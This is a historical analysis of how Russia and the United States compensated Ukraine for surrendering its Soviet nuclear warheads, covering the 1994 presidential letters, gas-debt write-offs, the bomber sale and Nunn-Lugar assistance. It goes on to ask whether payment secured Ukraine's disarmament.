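Ukraine had given up its tactical warheads before agreeing on a price for them. It still had leverage because Russia wanted the strategic warheads, and Ukraine could demand payment for the tactical ones as a condition of releasing the rest. Ukrainian diplomats made this demand at the three-way meeting in London in August 1993, and the Rada made it more bluntly in November.

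In London the Russians refused to supply any fuel as compensation for the tactical warheads. Talbott afterwards suggested to Mamedov that Russia write off part of Ukraine's gas debt, which was then $1.5 to 2 billion. He argued that Russia had little prospect of collecting the money given the state of the Ukrainian economy, so it might as well forgive some of the debt in exchange for an agreement.

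Moscow had disliked the idea of debt relief when the Americans proposed it for the strategic warheads. Dubinin thought the Americans were undercutting his talks with Kyiv, and Mamedov had warned Talbott that many Russians would resent American meddling in what they saw as "a family affair". But for the tactical warheads, debt relief was easier than supplying fuel, because Russia's atomic energy ministry would not have to manufacture anything, and more discreet, because cancelling a debt would attract far less notice than sending extra trainloads of fuel assemblies.

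By the Washington talks of January 1994, Russia was ready to cancel some debt, but Mamedov said it could not announce this. Other former Soviet republics had also had tactical weapons on their territory, and Moscow feared they would ask for payment too.

At least one of those claims, Belarus's, would probably have been small. Budjeryn (2022), in *Proliferation and Succession*, counts some 2,600 tactical weapons in Ukraine and more than 100 in Belarus. At the rate Russia and Ukraine later discussed, roughly $180,000 per warhead, 100 warheads would have cost Russia $18 million. Moscow may have worried more about the precedent than the money. Paying openly for weapons that it already held and had always called Russian would have encouraged the republics to claim other Soviet property.

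### The presidential letters

When the Washington talks ended on 4 January, Ukraine was willing to promise a date by which the last warhead would leave, and Russia was willing to promise payment for the tactical warheads, but neither would make its promise public. After Mamedov had left for New York, American officials proposed putting both promises in private letters and drafted the texts. Shmarov and Tarasyuk accepted them at a hastily arranged meeting in the Ukrainian embassy. Talbott telephoned Mamedov, who tentatively agreed.

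In his letter, Kravchuk committed Ukraine to transferring all its nuclear warheads by 1 June 1996. Yeltsin promised to compensate Ukraine for the HEU in the tactical warheads and to agree on the exact figure within four months. Clinton acknowledged receiving both commitments.

Pifer gives the withdrawal period as 24½ months, which must be a slip, because 24½ months from 14 January 1994 would have ended in January 1996. In the White House's *Trilateral Meeting with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia on Security Issues* (1994), a record of the presidents' conversation before the signing, Yeltsin gives it as 28½ months. That period would have ended at the end of May 1996, which fits the deadline.

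In that twenty-minute conversation, Yeltsin told the others that the letters formed a package with the statement and annex, and that their signatures had "legal, political and moral power". He said that Russia and Ukraine would negotiate the amount for the tactical warheads in line with the Massandra accords. He also wanted Russia's costs for storing and transporting weapons taken into account, so Ukraine could expect deductions from that amount.

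The letters differed greatly in precision. Anyone with access to the storage sites could check on 1 June 1996 whether Ukraine had kept Kravchuk's promise. Yeltsin had promised only to reach agreement on a number, so he could comply by agreeing to a low one. Clinton's letter made the United States a witness to the bargain but did not oblige it to pay if Russia failed to.

Secrecy also created a problem for Kravchuk. The Rada had made payment for the tactical warheads one of its conditions, but he could not openly show the deputies the promise of payment he had obtained. News of the letters eventually got out, and some people called them secret protocols.

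### From $400–520 million to $199 million

At talks in February 1994, Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on monthly schedules for warheads and fuel. They also agreed that Russia would write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's debt, but they had not settled the exact figure, which Yeltsin had promised by the middle of May.

For 2,500 warheads, the estimated debt relief is $160,000 to $208,000 each. At the contract price of $23,800 per kilogram, this is equivalent to 7 to 9 kg of HEU, about half the central estimate for a strategic warhead. The figure may be lower because tactical warheads contained less HEU, or because Russia had already subtracted its costs.

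Two years later the governments still had not signed an agreement on the debt, and Ukraine was running out of bargaining power. *The Lost Nuclear Missile Shield of Ukraine*, Filatov's 2019 memoir of the disarmament, reports that Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, put the share of warheads still to be removed at 26% in January 1996. That is about 500 of 1,944.

In May 1996 the dispute threatened to stop the final shipments. Kuchma and Chernomyrdin met in Moscow in the middle of the month and agreed in principle to take $450 million off Ukraine's energy debt, which had grown to about $4 billion, but they signed nothing. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine May Get Compensation for Tactical Nuclear Warheads*, some Ukrainian officials believed Russia was linking the payment to a separate demand that Ukraine's navy give up its bases in Sevastopol.

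Kyiv and Moscow did not yet have a binding settlement when the last two trains left on 31 May, though Pifer writes that they "worked it out". The next day, Tarnoff (1996), the acting US secretary of state, reported in *Your Bilateral Visits to Ukraine and Portugal*, a memorandum to Defense Secretary William Perry, that Russia and Ukraine had still not signed, apparently because of "technical issues" about how to pay the $450 million. Ukraine gave up the last of its warheads with a confidential letter and an agreement in principle, but no signed document on the debt. It could have held back a few trainloads, but it would then have missed a deadline that its president had promised to Clinton and put a growing relationship with Washington at risk.

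In May 1997, when the two countries divided the Black Sea Fleet, Russia credited Ukraine with $200 million for the tactical warheads, rather than the earlier $450 million, and $526 million for ships. The Jamestown Foundation describes both sums as refunds for fleet assets, to be deducted from a state debt that Ukraine had to pay by 2007. Describing the warhead payment this way is an understandable mistake, since it was part of the naval settlement.

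The last recorded agreement on this debt relief dates from 16 February 2000, when representatives of the Russian and Ukrainian finance ministries met in Kyiv. Russia undertook to write off $1,099 million of Ukrainian debt, of which $199 million was for the fissile material in the tactical warheads. The Russian Foreign Ministry disclosed this in June, after officials in Kyiv had said that Ukraine had shipped $3 billion worth of warheads to Russia. In its statement, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Denies Ukraine Claim over Nuclear Warhead Transfer Debts* (2000), the ministry said the accounting was still in progress, eight years after the tactical warheads had left Ukraine.

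The ministry called the payment a "gesture of goodwill". That description is hard to reconcile with the 1994 Kremlin meeting, where Yeltsin presented his letter as part of the bargain and received Ukraine's withdrawal date in return.

At $199 million, Russia paid about $80,000 per warhead, enough to buy 3.3 kg of HEU at the contract price. The ministry did not explain why the sum was so much lower than $450 million. The figures for 1997 and 2000 are almost identical, so they look more like one sum carried forward than the remainder of a larger debt that Russia had partly cancelled before 1997. Deductions for storage and transport could explain part of the drop. Ukraine may also have accepted less for the warheads to get better terms on the fleet. The timing also suggests a simpler reason, that Ukraine had lost bargaining power. It still had strategic warheads to withhold when the figure was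 $450 million, but it had had none for a year when the figure was $200 million.

According to the same statement, Russia supplied a total of 1,800 fuel assemblies for the strategic warheads between 1993 and 1998. A VVER-1000 assembly holds roughly 430 kg of uranium, so these contained at most about 770 tonnes of LEU. At the annex's rate of half a tonne per warhead, the whole arsenal would have required 970 tonnes, a quarter more. Russia therefore seems to have compensated Ukraine for the later warheads at a lower rate, closer to one fuel assembly each.

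### The value of cancelling a doubtful debt

A write-off of $450 million is worth $450 million only if the debtor would otherwise have paid. Suppose that Ukraine would either have paid in full or not at all. The expected value of the write-off is then the amount multiplied by the chance of payment:

| Chance that Ukraine would have paid | Expected value of cancelling $450 million | Expected value of cancelling $199 million |
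|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45 million | $20 million |
| 25% | $113 million | $50 million |
| 50% | $225 million | $100 million |
| 90% | $405 million | $179 million |

In this example, Russia's expected loss equals Ukraine's expected gain. So if Russia was giving up very little because it would never have collected the money, as Talbott argued, Ukraine was also receiving very little for its uranium. A tonne of reactor fuel, by contrast, was worth the same to a power station however bad Ukraine's credit was.

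The write-off looks even smaller given the size of Ukraine's total debt. Suppose Ukraine owed $4 billion in 1996 and could only ever have paid $1 billion. After the cancellation of $450 million, it would have owed $3.55 billion and still have paid $1 billion, so neither country's cash position would have changed.

Delay reduced the value further. At a discount rate of 5%, a credit of $199 million in February 2000 was worth about $150 million in January 1994.

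Still, both governments argued over the write-off for years, which they probably would not have done if it had been worthless. Part of its value was political, since a Ukrainian president could present $450 million as payment for the warheads while Russian officials could tell themselves that it had cost them nothing. But Russia could also collect debt even if Ukraine had no cash. At Massandra it had offered to take warships in place of $2.5 billion, and it later accepted ships and bombers. Because Ukraine could pay in military equipment, each dollar of cancelled debt left it with a dollar's worth of equipment to keep or sell elsewhere. Talbott was probably right that Russia would not soon receive much money, but he underestimated what the debt was worth to Russia.

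### Belarus and Kazakhstan

The Trilateral Statement, printed in *Statement by the Presidents of the United States, Russia, and Ukraine* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), said that arrangements existed for "fair and timely compensation" to Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, to be paid as the warheads on their territory went to Russia. But the annex set out deliveries only for Ukraine, and Kazakhstan and Belarus did not sign the statement.

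Kazakhstan would have been due far more than Belarus. By Budjeryn's count, Kazakhstan had 1,040 warheads on its SS-18 missiles and 370 cruise missiles for its bombers. Ukraine's first exchange implied a value of $390,000 per warhead. At that rate, Kazakhstan's uranium was worth about $550 million. Belarus had 81 strategic warheads, worth about $32 million.

Belarus and Kazakhstan had less bargaining power than Ukraine. Belarus had ratified START I and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, before the presidents promised it anything, and Kazakhstan joined the treaty a month after the signing of the Trilateral Statement. By the end of 1994, all 40 of Kazakhstan's bombers and 45 of the 81 Belarusian missiles were in Russia. Pifer, who describes these removals, records no payment to Kazakhstan for the uranium. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus has said that Kazakhstan did receive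 compensation, but he was complaining about his own country's treatment and gave no details.

Accounts of what Belarus received conflict. Euroradio's *Cost of withdrawing nuclear weapons from Belarus explained* quotes Lukashenko as saying in 2014 that the country had given up the weapons "absolutely for free". Stanislav Shushkevich, who led Belarus when it agreed to disarm, recalls $59 million from the United States, and his foreign minister recalls more than $100 million on top of that. Both men were talking about American assistance, not compensation for uranium.

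Valery Tsepkalo, a former first deputy foreign minister of Belarus, gives a different account in an interview, Daminov and Tsepkalo's *nuclear disarmament and uranium deal*. He says he heard about the HEU purchase agreement informally from a member of an American delegation and decided to seek a share for Belarus. After six months of almost weekly trips to Moscow, he persuaded Russia to allot Belarus $420 million, which the country used to settle a debt for 25 million barrels of oil.

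If this is true, Belarus did far better than Ukraine, because the sum is thirteen times what the uranium in Belarus's strategic warheads was worth at Ukraine's rate. Tsepkalo thought that the uranium the Americans bought came from tactical weapons, and he admits that nobody in Belarus knew how many of these had been there, if any. His claim was close to what Mamedov had feared in January 1994, a republic asking for money for tactical warheads that had already gone. But he is describing his own success, and some of his other details are unreliable. For example, he values all of Ukraine's fuel at $160 million, which is the size of the American advances to Russia.

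Russia and Belarus settled some debts in January 1996. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Minsk Announces Debt Deal with Russia*, Russia erased a gas bill of $510 million. In exchange, Belarus gave up $250 million held in a Russian state bank and waived transit fees on Russian oil and gas. These terms include no payment for warheads. The settlement also seems too early to be the one Tsepkalo describes, because he says he negotiated with Yevgeny Primakov as foreign minister, and Primakov took that post only that month. Russia may have offset a Belarusian claim for uranium against energy debts later in the decade, but the 1994 promise gave Belarus no published price or schedule for judging the result.

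### Bombers and missiles for gas debt

Ukraine also paid off some of its debt with the aircraft and missiles that had carried the warheads. Russia accepted that Ukraine owned the aircraft and missiles, so the two governments could bargain over them as buyer and seller.

Russia and Ukraine took four years to agree on the bombers. In December 1995 Russia wanted all of them, along with their cruise missiles, and valued the bombers at $200 million. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Ukraine asked for substantially more. The talks stalled until April 1999, when a special session of Russia's Security Council decided to restart them. NTI suggests that the Kosovo crisis, in which NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, may have influenced the decision.

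Under the agreement reached that year, Russia received eight Tu-160s, three Tu-95s and 581 cruise missiles in exchange for $285 million of gas debt, according to NTI's *Ukraine Bomber Decommissioning* (2021). FlightGlobal put that sum at about a third of what Ukraine had first wanted. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Eliminates Last of Its Strategic Bombers* lists 582 missiles.

Ukraine got a better price for its bombers by waiting. In 1995 Russia offered $200 million for the whole bomber force, and four years later it gave $285 million for a quarter of the aircraft plus the missiles. The comparison is rough, because the first figure may not have included the missiles, and Russia may have wanted the aircraft more after Kosovo. The credit for the tactical warheads, by contrast, fell from $450 million to $199 million over much the same period. The bombers stayed on Ukrainian airfields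 until Russia agreed to a price, whereas the tactical warheads had been in Russia since 1992.

The Arms Control Association reported that Ukraine also returned 19 of its 130 SS-19 missiles to Russia and destroyed the other 111. Pifer says Russia usually paid for such purchases by writing down Ukrainian debt. Neither source gives a price for the missiles.

The bomber sale looks much worse in hindsight. Reporters at the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL matched old serial numbers to aircraft that Russia now flies against Ukraine, and an earlier RFE/RL investigation found that Russia had also fired some of the cruise missiles at Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia using bombers it received from Ukraine in 1999, RFE/RL reports* gives the price as $275 million and calls it a tenth of the assets' real value. The United States spent $13 million on dismantling or converting most of the other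 bombers and 483 cruise missiles. Ukraine could have scrapped the last eleven bombers in the same way, which would have earned it no debt relief but would have kept them from Russia.

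## American assistance and what it paid for

Ukraine destroyed most of its missiles, silos and bombers with American help through the Nunn-Lugar programme. Congress set up the programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, in 1991 to help the former Soviet republics transport, store and eliminate nuclear weapons safely. Amy Woolf of the Congressional Research Service puts its funding at about $300 to $400 million a year for all the republics (*Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, 2002). The National Security Archive (2019) describes it as Defense Department money redirected to dismantling. This was literally true for the first two years, when the department had to find the money in its other accounts.

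### Dismantling, reward and economic support

Most American aid to Ukraine under the Nunn-Lugar program paid for dismantling weapons. The United States also used the prospect of more aid, along with presidential visits, to reward Kyiv for agreeing to disarm. Separate funds under the FREEDOM Support Act, a 1992 law on aid to the former Soviet republics, supported economic and political reform.

American assistance was not compensation, because the amounts did not depend on the value of what Ukraine gave up. Economic aid came closest, since it could leave Ukraine better off, but republics that had never held strategic weapons could get it too. Some of the dismantling aid also left Ukraine with useful things, such as cranes, bulldozers and houses for retired missile officers, but these were by-products, and nobody counted their value toward payment for the uranium.

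Kyiv had a financial reason to keep compensation and assistance separate. The uranium in the strategic warheads was worth roughly $760 million as fuel. If Russia could have counted American dismantling aid towards that sum, Ukraine would in effect have paid for its own disarmament with its uranium.

Whether members of Congress could defend the money as military spending depended on its purpose. Congress had given the programme three priorities: destroying weapons, moving and storing them safely, and preventing their spread. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected to some spending outside these priorities. Its *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) questioned the funding for defence conversion, which meant helping arms factories switch to civilian products, and suggested that Congress hold back large sums for it in Russia until the early projects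 had shown results. A cash payment for the value of warheads would have been much harder to justify.

### Conditions on the aid

The Bush administration and Congress had assumed that most of the initial $400 million would go to Russia. American officials then suggested to the Ukrainians that they could have a share, and Kyiv raised this directly with Lugar, who visited regularly. By the end of 1992 Bush had written to Kravchuk offering to help pay for disarmament. Clinton repeated the offer by telephone just after taking office.

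Pifer explains that Washington would release the aid only after the Rada had ratified the Lisbon Protocol and approved Ukraine's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This led to a deadlock because many deputies wanted to know who would pay for disarmament before they voted for it.

In the spring of 1993 the Clinton administration reviewed its policy towards Ukraine. Officials agreed that the weapons should be removed and argued mainly about whether to use more incentives or more pressure. In June they changed the condition for aid, so that it could begin once Ukraine started to deactivate its missiles by removing the warheads. That month Les Aspin, the defence secretary, told the Ukrainians that the warheads could stay in Ukraine for a time before going to Russia.

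The new condition was easier for Kravchuk to meet, since he could order the armed forces to remove warheads but not the Rada to ratify a treaty. It also gave the United States an earlier benefit, although missile crews could put the warheads back. By July Ukraine was removing the warheads from 20 SS-19s, which carried up to 120 in total. Washington also relaxed its terms for inviting Kravchuk to the White House, from prior ratification to a commitment to deactivate the missiles and a substantial start on the work.

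The two governments still disagreed about which missiles to include. Morozov, Ukraine's defence minister, said that deactivating the modern SS-24s would be politically very difficult. Aspin replied that leaving them out would alarm the Russians and make it harder to win Senate support for the aid. This argument helped Aspin by presenting the demand as a fact about American politics, but it was probably also true. By late November Ukraine had begun removing warheads from some SS-24s as well.

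### The framework agreement of October 1993

The Defense Department needed a legal agreement with Kyiv before it could spend anything in Ukraine. James Goodby, an American ambassador, began negotiating one in the summer of 1993, and the two governments concluded it on 25 October, during a visit by Secretary of State Warren Christopher. The agreement covered eliminating strategic nuclear arms and preventing proliferation.

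Officials called it an umbrella agreement because each kind of work needed its own implementing agreement under it. The governments concluded several of these in December 1993, on eliminating strategic arms, controlling exports and accounting for nuclear materials. To add money for any of these purposes, they had to amend the corresponding agreement. The agreements gave the United States the right to check how Ukraine used the aid.

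The Rada ratified START I and the Lisbon Protocol without conditions only in February 1994. Under the original American terms, Goodby could have negotiated the framework agreement before then, but the Defense Department could not have begun providing aid under it.

### Promises from 1994 to 1996

In the Trilateral Statement of January 1994, the United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million in Nunn-Lugar aid and said it would try to provide more. Seven weeks later Kravchuk visited Washington, and he and Clinton set out a larger package in a joint statement, printed as Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint Statement on Development of U.S.-Ukrainian Friendship and Partnership* (1994). It had three parts:

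- $177 million in Nunn-Lugar aid that the United States had already committed
- a further $175 million in Nunn-Lugar aid, of which $100 million was for the 1994 fiscal year and $75 million was a request that Clinton would make to Congress for 1995
- up to $350 million in economic aid for the 1994 fiscal year

These amounts add up to $702 million, which is the $700 million package Pifer describes. Only half of it was for disarmament and related work.

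These figures are easy to double-count. The $177 million in the joint statement was almost certainly the $175 million minimum from January, stated as a slightly different total. The "additional" $175 million was new, so Clinton had roughly doubled the Nunn-Lugar promise. When Kuchma came to Washington in November 1994, Clinton announced $200 million in assistance for fiscal year 1995, which may have included the $75 million he had already promised Kravchuk.

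By the end of April 1996, the Defense Department had notified Congress of almost $400 million in planned Nunn-Lugar spending for Ukraine, according to the White House fact sheet reproduced with *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*. This total dates from the start of the programme, so it includes the earlier Nunn-Lugar commitments, but not the economic aid or the $60 million advance paid to Russia for reactor fuel.

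### Payments up to 1996

After the United States promised Nunn-Lugar aid, the Defense Department notified Congress of its plan for a project and had to wait at least 15 days before it could obligate the money, usually by signing a contract. It disbursed the money when it paid the bills. The figures below come from the 1994 audit and its sequel, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The totals for May 1995 are sums of the separate Ukrainian projects.

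| | Planned or notified | Obligated | Disbursed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Nunn-Lugar aid to Ukraine, June 1994 | $273 million | $12 million | $0.03 million |
| All Nunn-Lugar aid to Ukraine, May 1995 | $324 million | $158 million | $25 million |
| Eliminating strategic arms only, June 1994 | $185 million | $4.7 million | $0.03 million |
| Eliminating strategic arms only, May 1995 | $205 million | $90 million | $19 million |

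Five months after the Trilateral Statement, the United States had paid out only about $30,000 in aid, although Ukraine had sent Russia 60 warheads in March alone. By the spring of 1995, Ukraine had sent about 700 warheads, and the Defense Department had paid out less than 8% of the aid it had notified to Congress.

Disbursements understate the programme's progress because the department often paid its contractors long after they had done the work. GAO found that by March 1995 contractors had done $52.5 million worth of work on eliminating strategic arms in Ukraine, six times the $8.8 million that the department had recorded as paid. The work was still worth only about a quarter of the sum notified for this purpose.

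The programme grew quickly after that. By August 1996 the department had notified Congress of about $267 million for dismantling in Ukraine and had requested another $47 million, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996). Ukraine's share was larger than Russia's $236 million, although Russia had far more missiles and bombers. Russia had been dismantling such weapons for decades and could meet its START I limits without help, but GAO concluded that Ukraine probably could not. Ukraine also gained when the department moved $60 million from Russian chemical weapons projects to dismantling in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, because Clinton could not certify that Russia was meeting its international obligations on biological weapons.

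By August 1996, two months after the last warhead left Ukraine, the department had disbursed about a third of its notified dismantling money across the four republics. This did not necessarily break a promise, since Ukraine still had to destroy many of its silos and did not finish until October 2001. But it meant Ukraine had to rely on American goodwill for much of the remaining aid.

### What the money bought

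The Defense Department's earliest deliveries were cranes, all-terrain vehicles, communications equipment, truck batteries, power saws and fuel, sent after Ukraine made an emergency request for help moving warheads. Ukraine used these supplies to take warheads off the missiles and return the warheads to Russia. The aid therefore also helped Ukraine keep to the timetable on which it was earning its reactor fuel.

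The SS-19s were harder to dismantle because workers had to drain their liquid propellant before cutting them up. Ukraine had no plant for this. The United States planned to spend more than $30 million on one, and it was complete by September 1996. The United States also paid for tanks and a depot to hold nearly 4,000 tonnes of the propellant, and for a contractor to destroy the silos. START I required Ukraine to destroy the SS-24 silos but not the missiles, and in 1996 Ukraine was still considering using those missiles to launch satellites.

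Much of the American assistance had little to do with missiles. Of the $324 million notified by May 1995, $205 million was for eliminating strategic arms, $50 million for defence conversion and $10 million for other nuclear infrastructure. The remaining $59 million or so was for smaller projects such as reactor safety, export controls, protection of nuclear materials and a centre to give weapons scientists civilian work. In one conversion project, an American company and Hartron, a Ukrainian firm that had made missile guidance systems, joined to produce control systems for nuclear power stations. Such projects could help the Ukrainian economy, but they did not reduce the cost of destroying missile silos.

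### Slow delivery and American contractors

American officials blamed Ukraine for much of the delay. They told GAO that it had taken nearly a year to sign the agreement on dismantling missiles and bombers, which held up the first $135 million. Ukraine had also not responded to proposed dates for technical meetings on emergency equipment and a communications link, so the department could not start buying either.

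The complaint about the missing signature is only partly fair. If the agreement was among those concluded in December 1993, the year of delay began around the start of 1993. Until June, the United States was refusing to provide the aid before the Rada voted, so an earlier signature would have released no money in those months. The Defense Department also lost access to $212 million of its 1992 authority for the whole programme because it did not transfer the money from other accounts within two years. Officials attributed this to slow negotiations and changing projects.

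Ukraine also had little control over how the United States spent the money. The department supplied goods and services instead of cash, and American companies received many of the contracts. In the Hartron project, for example, the $5 million grant went to the American partner, which put in $14 million of its own. The department said that by May 1995 conversion projects in the four republics had created 93 jobs for Americans and 1,475 for former Soviet defence workers. Ukrainian firms did receive some of the work, including the design of the propellant plant.

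Paying in goods made it easier to show Congress that the aid was serving its purpose, but Kyiv could not use a crane or an American engineer's time to pay gas bills or officers' pensions. Ukraine also raised concerns about how the Americans would conduct audits, which the two governments took some months to resolve. The department scheduled an audit in Ukraine for June 1995.

### Estimates of the full cost

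In 1994 American officials planned to cover more than 70% of the estimated cost of dismantling Ukraine's missiles, silos and bombers. If that share was the $185 million then planned for eliminating strategic arms, they expected the whole job to cost less than about $265 million. By August 1996 the money notified and requested came to $314 million, so either that estimate was too low or the work had expanded.

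Ukrainians cited figures many times higher. Zlenko put the figure at $2.2 billion, and Kostenko, in The Ukrainian Week, attributed a figure of $6 billion to American experts. The $400 million notified by April 1996 was 18% of Zlenko's figure and less than 7% of Kostenko's.

Much of the gap between the American estimate and Zlenko's arises because his includes housing and retraining and uses American prices, although Ukrainian labour was far cheaper. Housing alone could have cost more than destroying the weapons. Ukrainian law required the state to house officers before demobilising them, and the missile forces needed about 6,000 homes. The United States planned to provide 428 for $30 million, or about $70,000 each, a high price that included setting up new housing factories. At that price, 6,000 homes would have cost $420 million. With the $314 million for dismantling, the total would have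 been about $730 million, still only a third of Zlenko's estimate.

Kostenko's figure of $6 billion is much harder to explain. It comes to about $27 million for each of Ukraine's 220 missiles and bombers, and is nearly twice the $3.2 billion that the Defense Department expected to spend on the entire Nunn-Lugar programme, in all four republics, up to 2001. Kostenko did not name the experts, and he was speaking three decades later. He also recalled that the Americans had planned a special fund for Ukraine's disarmament, but they never committed anything close to $6 billion. The figure might be plausible if it included cleaning up the bases, resettling the officers and converting the missile factories, all at American rates.

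Ukrainian officials had a stronger complaint about housing. They told GAO in 1995 that Ukraine could not afford all the homes it needed and that dismantling might slow if officers had no prospect of getting one. The American plan covered about 7% of the homes, which left Ukraine to provide the other 5,600 or so.

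## Whether compensation secured Ukraine's cooperation, and whether it was fair

Ukraine would probably have given up its nuclear weapons eventually even if Russia had paid nothing for the uranium. But it probably would not have agreed in January 1994 to send them all away within two and a half years unless Russia had promised to pay. Ukraine's agreement does not prove that the payment was fair, since a government under pressure can accept a poor price.

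### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Payment was necessary if Ukraine would have refused to cooperate without it. It was sufficient if it would have persuaded Ukraine without security assurances, American aid or outside pressure. It was merely helpful if it brought agreement sooner or made the agreement easier to defend at home. The answer also depends on whether the decision in question is Ukraine's choice to become a non-nuclear state at all or its choice to sign a particular deal in a particular month.

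Ukraine first decided to give up nuclear weapons before anyone had discussed a price. The Rada renounced them in July 1990 and again in October 1991, and that December Kravchuk agreed that all the weapons would be gone by the end of 1994. A senior Ukrainian diplomat later told Pifer that after the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 only the terms remained open. The historian Robin Möser, in the exchange with Pifer and colleagues, goes further and writes that the question of "whether" never arose. That is a little too strong, because Sinovets, who interviewed Kravchuk in 2016, believes he was interested in a Ukrainian deterrent in early 1992, and some Rada deputies wanted one for longer.

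Payment alone was clearly not enough to secure Ukraine's cooperation. Dubinin offered reactor fuel at the first session of talks in January 1993, and Ukraine took a year to accept. The Massandra agreement collapsed that September, although the two governments had already settled how Russia would pay for the strategic warheads, on much the same terms as those agreed four months later. By January 1994 the United States had joined the negotiations and added money and security assurances, and Russia had agreed to pay for the tactical warheads too. Any of these additions could have been decisive.

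The best evidence that payment was necessary concerns the tactical warheads. Pifer recalls that at the Washington talks in January 1994, the Ukrainians were adamant that there could be no deal unless Russia paid for the uranium in them. Ukraine had made the same demand in London the previous August and in the Rada's resolution in November, which makes it less likely that its negotiators were exaggerating. Yet Ukraine sent off the last trains in May 1996 without a signed agreement on the debt, and eventually settled for less than half of the $450 million under discussion. It seems to have needed a promise of payment in order to sign, though it did not insist on receiving the money before it delivered.

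### The votes in the Rada

Dubinin and Pifer between them record how the Rada voted on the treaties:

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 1993 | Kravchuk's package of treaties | Fewer than 170 votes, with 221 needed |
| 18 November 1993 | START I and the Lisbon Protocol, with conditions | Passed |
| 3 February 1994 | START I and the Lisbon Protocol, without the conditions | Passed, 260–3 |
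| 3 February 1994 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not passed |
| 16 November 1994 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a claim to own the weapons | Passed, 301–8 |

The Rada reversed itself in eleven weeks, during which the presidents signed the Trilateral Statement. The statement also contained security assurances and American aid, and the deputies voted on the whole package, so the reversal does not by itself show that compensation won them over. Kyiv had been most insistent on payment for the tactical warheads, but Russia's promise to pay for them was in a confidential letter that Kravchuk could not openly show the deputies.

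Ukraine's isolation from the West also looked more dangerous after the party of the ultranationalist Vladimir Zhirinovsky did well in the Russian elections of December 1993. Washington and Moscow had both refused to recognise the November vote. Dubinin quotes Kravchuk as later saying that Ukraine had been "on the brink of an economic blockade and international isolation".

The deputies were less united than the 260 to 3 vote for unconditional ratification suggests, because nearly 190 of the Rada's 450 seats were vacant or held by deputies who were absent or abstained. In July 1993, 226 deputies had voted for the doctrine that Ukraine owned the weapons. If the membership had not changed, at least 36 of them must also have voted for unconditional ratification. For these deputies, at least, claiming ownership was compatible with giving the weapons up on acceptable terms. The Rada also did not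 drop all its demands. According to Dubinin, who dates the vote to 4 February, the deputies told the government to step up its work on agreements that would fulfil the November resolution.

The deputies did not approve the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the same occasion. Ukraine had to join the treaty to receive the security assurances, but not to start exchanging warheads for fuel. The deputies therefore cleared the way for the exchange first and held back the step that would bring the assurances. This suggests that the fuel helped but was not enough to settle the matter.

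A newly elected Rada approved the treaty that November. By then fuel had been arriving for seven months, the Americans had added to the draft assurances a consultation clause that Kyiv wanted, and Kuchma had argued for the treaty in person. He was also due in Washington five days later, and American officials had let him know the visit would go much better after a vote. The deputies still wrote into their resolution that Ukraine owned the weapons. American and British lawyers thought the wording was acceptable, but the Russians did not. Ukraine eventually stated in an attached diplomatic note that it was joining as a non-nuclear state. The diplomats agreed on the text only hours before the ceremony in Budapest.

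Pifer has wondered whether Ukraine's government and the Rada were playing good cop and bad cop. In 2019 he asked a former senior Ukrainian official, who "deftly avoided" answering. If the government and the Rada were doing this, some of the Rada's resistance was meant to raise the price, and Ukraine needed less compensation than the Rada's votes suggest.

### Other reasons to disarm

Anti-nuclear feeling after Chornobyl was strongest at the start. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* describes how "anti-nuclear" came to mean "anti-Soviet" in the independence movement. This does much to explain the 1990 declaration, but little to explain why the Rada refused in November 1993 and agreed in February 1994, since the accident was about as distant on both dates.

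The same is true of the cost of keeping the weapons, which the government had understood almost from the beginning. Soon after independence, missile officers warned officials about the warheads' short service life and reviewed what an independent force would need. Ukraine would have had to build a control system, make tritium (a gas that boosts a warhead's explosion and decays within years) and replace old warheads. This would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government never mentioned the review in public, possibly because admitting that it could not afford the weapons would have weakened its bargaining position.

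When Kuchma urged the Rada to approve the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he said that producing warheads domestically would cost $160–200 billion over ten years. He was trying to frighten the deputies, and the figure is probably too high. But even a tenth of it would have been more than 20 times what the uranium in the strategic warheads was worth as fuel. Ukraine did not need a payment of $760 million to avoid a programme on that scale. The expense and the warheads' short remaining life are better reasons for selling early, while other governments were still willing to pay.

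Ukraine had a commercial reason to keep nuclear missiles, since its factories had built 70% of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles. Sinovets argues that START II removed this reason by banning land-based missiles with several warheads, which were the factories' speciality. The factories could no longer sell these missiles to Russia, so they had little to gain from a Ukrainian missile force.

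The effects of foreign pressure and the wish for Western ties are harder to separate from that of the payment. When Kravchuk had second thoughts on 12 January 1994, Clinton told him that backing out could do major damage to relations with the United States. A recollection published by the National Security Archive describes Kravchuk as looking for a way out of international isolation and economic decline. Foreign pressure gave Kravchuk a strong reason to agree, and compensation let him present the agreement as a sale. A surrender with nothing in return would have been much harder for him to defend, even if the alternative was a blockade.

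American policy may also have created some of the reluctance that the payment had to overcome. In 1993 a State Department intelligence adviser kept a sign on his desk that read "It's the nukes, stupid". Pifer thinks this fixation may have led some Ukrainians to see the weapons as a more valuable bargaining chip. The Atlantic Council's *US Wrongly Thought Nukes Were Ukraine’s Biggest Problem* quotes a later book in which he grants that removing the weapons must often have looked like Washington's "only goal" in the country. If so, Ukrainians had good reason to expect the Americans to lose interest once the warheads were gone, and reactor fuel would not have reassured them. Pifer considers it "more than coincidental" that the final progress came after Christopher visited Kyiv in October 1993 and described a broader relationship.

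### Belarus and Kazakhstan

The conduct of Belarus and Kazakhstan suggests that former Soviet republics did not have to be paid to disarm, since neither held out for compensation. Belarus joined both treaties before anyone promised it compensation, and Kazakhstan ratified START I as early as July 1992.

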